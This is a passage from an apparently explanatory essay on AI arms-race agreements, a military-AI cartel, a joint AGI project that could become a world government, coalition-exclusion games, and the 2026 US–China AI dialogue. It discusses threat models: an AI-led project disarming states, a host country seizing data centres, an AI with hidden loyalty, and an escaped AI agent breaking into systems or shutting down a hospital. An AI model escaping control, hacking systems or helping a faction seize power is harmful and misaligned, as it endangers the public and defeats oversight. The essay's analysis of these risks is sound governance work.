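| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie favour the assumptions in the first row and conclude that an agreement could be stable, provided each side can detect cheating quickly. If the victim could resume the race immediately, the defector's chance of winning would stay close to 50 per cent.

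Aarne and Petrie's value for V is probably too low for an agreement about shares of world power. If a state has half of the two sides' combined power and values power in proportion to how much it has, winning would double its position, so V would be 2. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating would then have to be caught with little delay. They also state that defection is never worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 1/V, but the threshold from their own inequality is 1 − 1/V. If V is 5, the risk would have to exceed 80 per cent, not 20 per cent.

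The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, as its authors acknowledge. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the threshold in the first row would fall from 74 to 61 per cent. States would be more willing to gamble because losing would be less bad.

Even a perfectly enforced guarantee of equal AI would cover only part of what makes a state powerful. Two states with equal AI could still differ in factories, energy and minerals, and the one that used its AI to build robots faster would pull ahead. Fixing each state's share of power would therefore also require limits on physical growth, which governments would find much harder to accept.

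### An AI cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states can limit AI directly. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and run through the whole economy. States would rather compete than let inspectors examine their AI models, data and methods, since this might expose military weaknesses and company secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

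Chips that could prove one narrow fact and reveal nothing else would weaken this objection. Until such chips exist and rivals trust them, Vaynman and Volpe propose the more modest aim of keeping military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on standards for weapons that use AI. Military systems might have to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or carry a technical watermark that civilian ones lack.

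Rockets are their example of how policy can create such a difference. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space launchers stayed above ground. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that purpose.

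Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, or because firms outside the cartel would lose access to large markets. States would join to make their rivals' weapons easier to see. But a system without a military watermark is not necessarily civilian, and a member that secretly prepared its delivery drones for war would gain surprise as well as numbers. Vaynman and Volpe warn that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. A cartel would need some way to detect those preparations, and would therefore face part of the inspection problem it was meant to avoid.

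The proposal also assumes that no power will stay far ahead for long. A state that expected to win outright would have little reason to make its forces easier to observe. Even a successful cartel would not fix each member's share of power, because members could still build as many marked weapons as they liked, though it could make a later agreement on weapon numbers easier to verify. If the cartel restricted outsiders' access to markets and technology, it would also help its members stay ahead of countries such as India.

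### A joint project or a world government

States could avoid a race by building AGI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on work in progress, argues that the first successful project might become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever ran the project would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If an intelligence explosion gave the project a large enough lead, its AI could run most of the economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to give power back would be up to the people running the project.

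This depends on a fast intelligence explosion that needs little from outsiders. If progress were slower, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until they got access too. Forethought also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

The note argues that if a world government is a real possibility, it would be better for a group of democratic governments to run the project than for one country or company. The members could then block any one of them that tried to take over. Their arrangement should be temporary, as it was for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that governments set up on interim terms in 1964 and reorganised in 1973. The note bases these recommendations only on the possibility of world government and doesn't weigh other considerations.

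Forethought also recommends fixed voting shares, because if votes depended on population, a member could use AI to gain votes by creating digital citizens. Suppose one member has 300 million citizens, another has 100 million, and each citizen counts equally. The smaller member starts with 25 per cent of the votes, but if it created 900 million digital citizens, it would have 77 per cent. Fixed shares would prevent this, but they could become as outdated as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council if populations changed for ordinary reasons.

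Members would have to verify that the AI had no hidden loyalty to one of them, and that no member was running a rival project at home. The host country would be the most dangerous defector. Its police and soldiers could seize the data centres, and if the AI was far ahead of all others, the host might gain control of the world. With V at 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a host that believed it had a 90 per cent chance of success would gain by trying. The members could lower that chance by spreading the data centres among several countries and requiring keys from all of them to run the AI.

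Excluded states would have their own reasons to interfere. If the democracies left out China and Russia, those two might see little difference between a joint project and an American one. They could steal the model, build a rival project with weaker safety measures or attack the data centres. Forethought therefore wants the members to give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty would be respected. It does not explain how a government with overwhelming power could make those assurances credible.

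An attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control failed over a similar problem. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government feared that the other would get what it wanted and then keep its advantage.

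### If 51 can exclude 49

Members of a coalition that excludes everyone else also have reason to worry that they will be excluded next. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If a larger economy grows faster, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until very few were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51.

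But foresight would not necessarily protect all 100. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied games of this kind in 2008. In a group of three equal members, two can exclude the third, and then neither can exclude the other. In a group of four, it takes three to exclude one, but two of those three would soon exclude the other, so nobody can safely begin. A group of four is therefore stable, which means that in a group of five, four can safely exclude the fifth.

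If members are exactly equal, exclusion is permanent and everyone thinks this far ahead, the stable group sizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. In Davidson's example of 100 people, a group of 51 would not be safe from one another, but a group of 64 could exclude the other 36 without fearing for themselves. Real states are unequal and make mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the example suggests that fear of setting a precedent could make the winning coalition larger without preventing one from forming.

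Davidson gives four reasons why the precedent might not stop a group of countries from outgrowing the rest:

- Its members might accept the risk, just as people join coups despite making later coups more likely.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold them together, and a smaller faction might have no comparable cause.
- They might use AI to make a binding promise never to split.
- The winner might be a single country, whose government could stop one part of its economy from abandoning the rest.

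He finds the arguments from ideology and government power especially convincing. Ideology seems less reliable, since shared communism did not keep the Soviet Union and China allied. A government can stop a region from breaking away, but the same problem could then arise within the country, where a few people with obedient AI systems could exclude most of their fellow citizens just as one bloc excludes another. Binding promises would be the most general solution if any of the methods for making them worked.

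### The US–China dialogue

So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it.

Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called them a dialogue on AI (*Urgent*, 2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt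 it.

The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it.

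In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to discuss keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Both also met Russia's representatives there that day. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue.

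None of these steps limits what either country may build or lets either side check what the other reports. A government that concealed an incident would protect its secrets and risk only the other side's trust. The channel could still prevent an accident, such as an escaped AI agent shutting down a foreign hospital, from looking like an attack. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

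The Cold War offers some hope that a small first step can lead to limits on weapons, though slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972. If AI-driven economies doubled every year, each would grow about 500-fold in those nine years.
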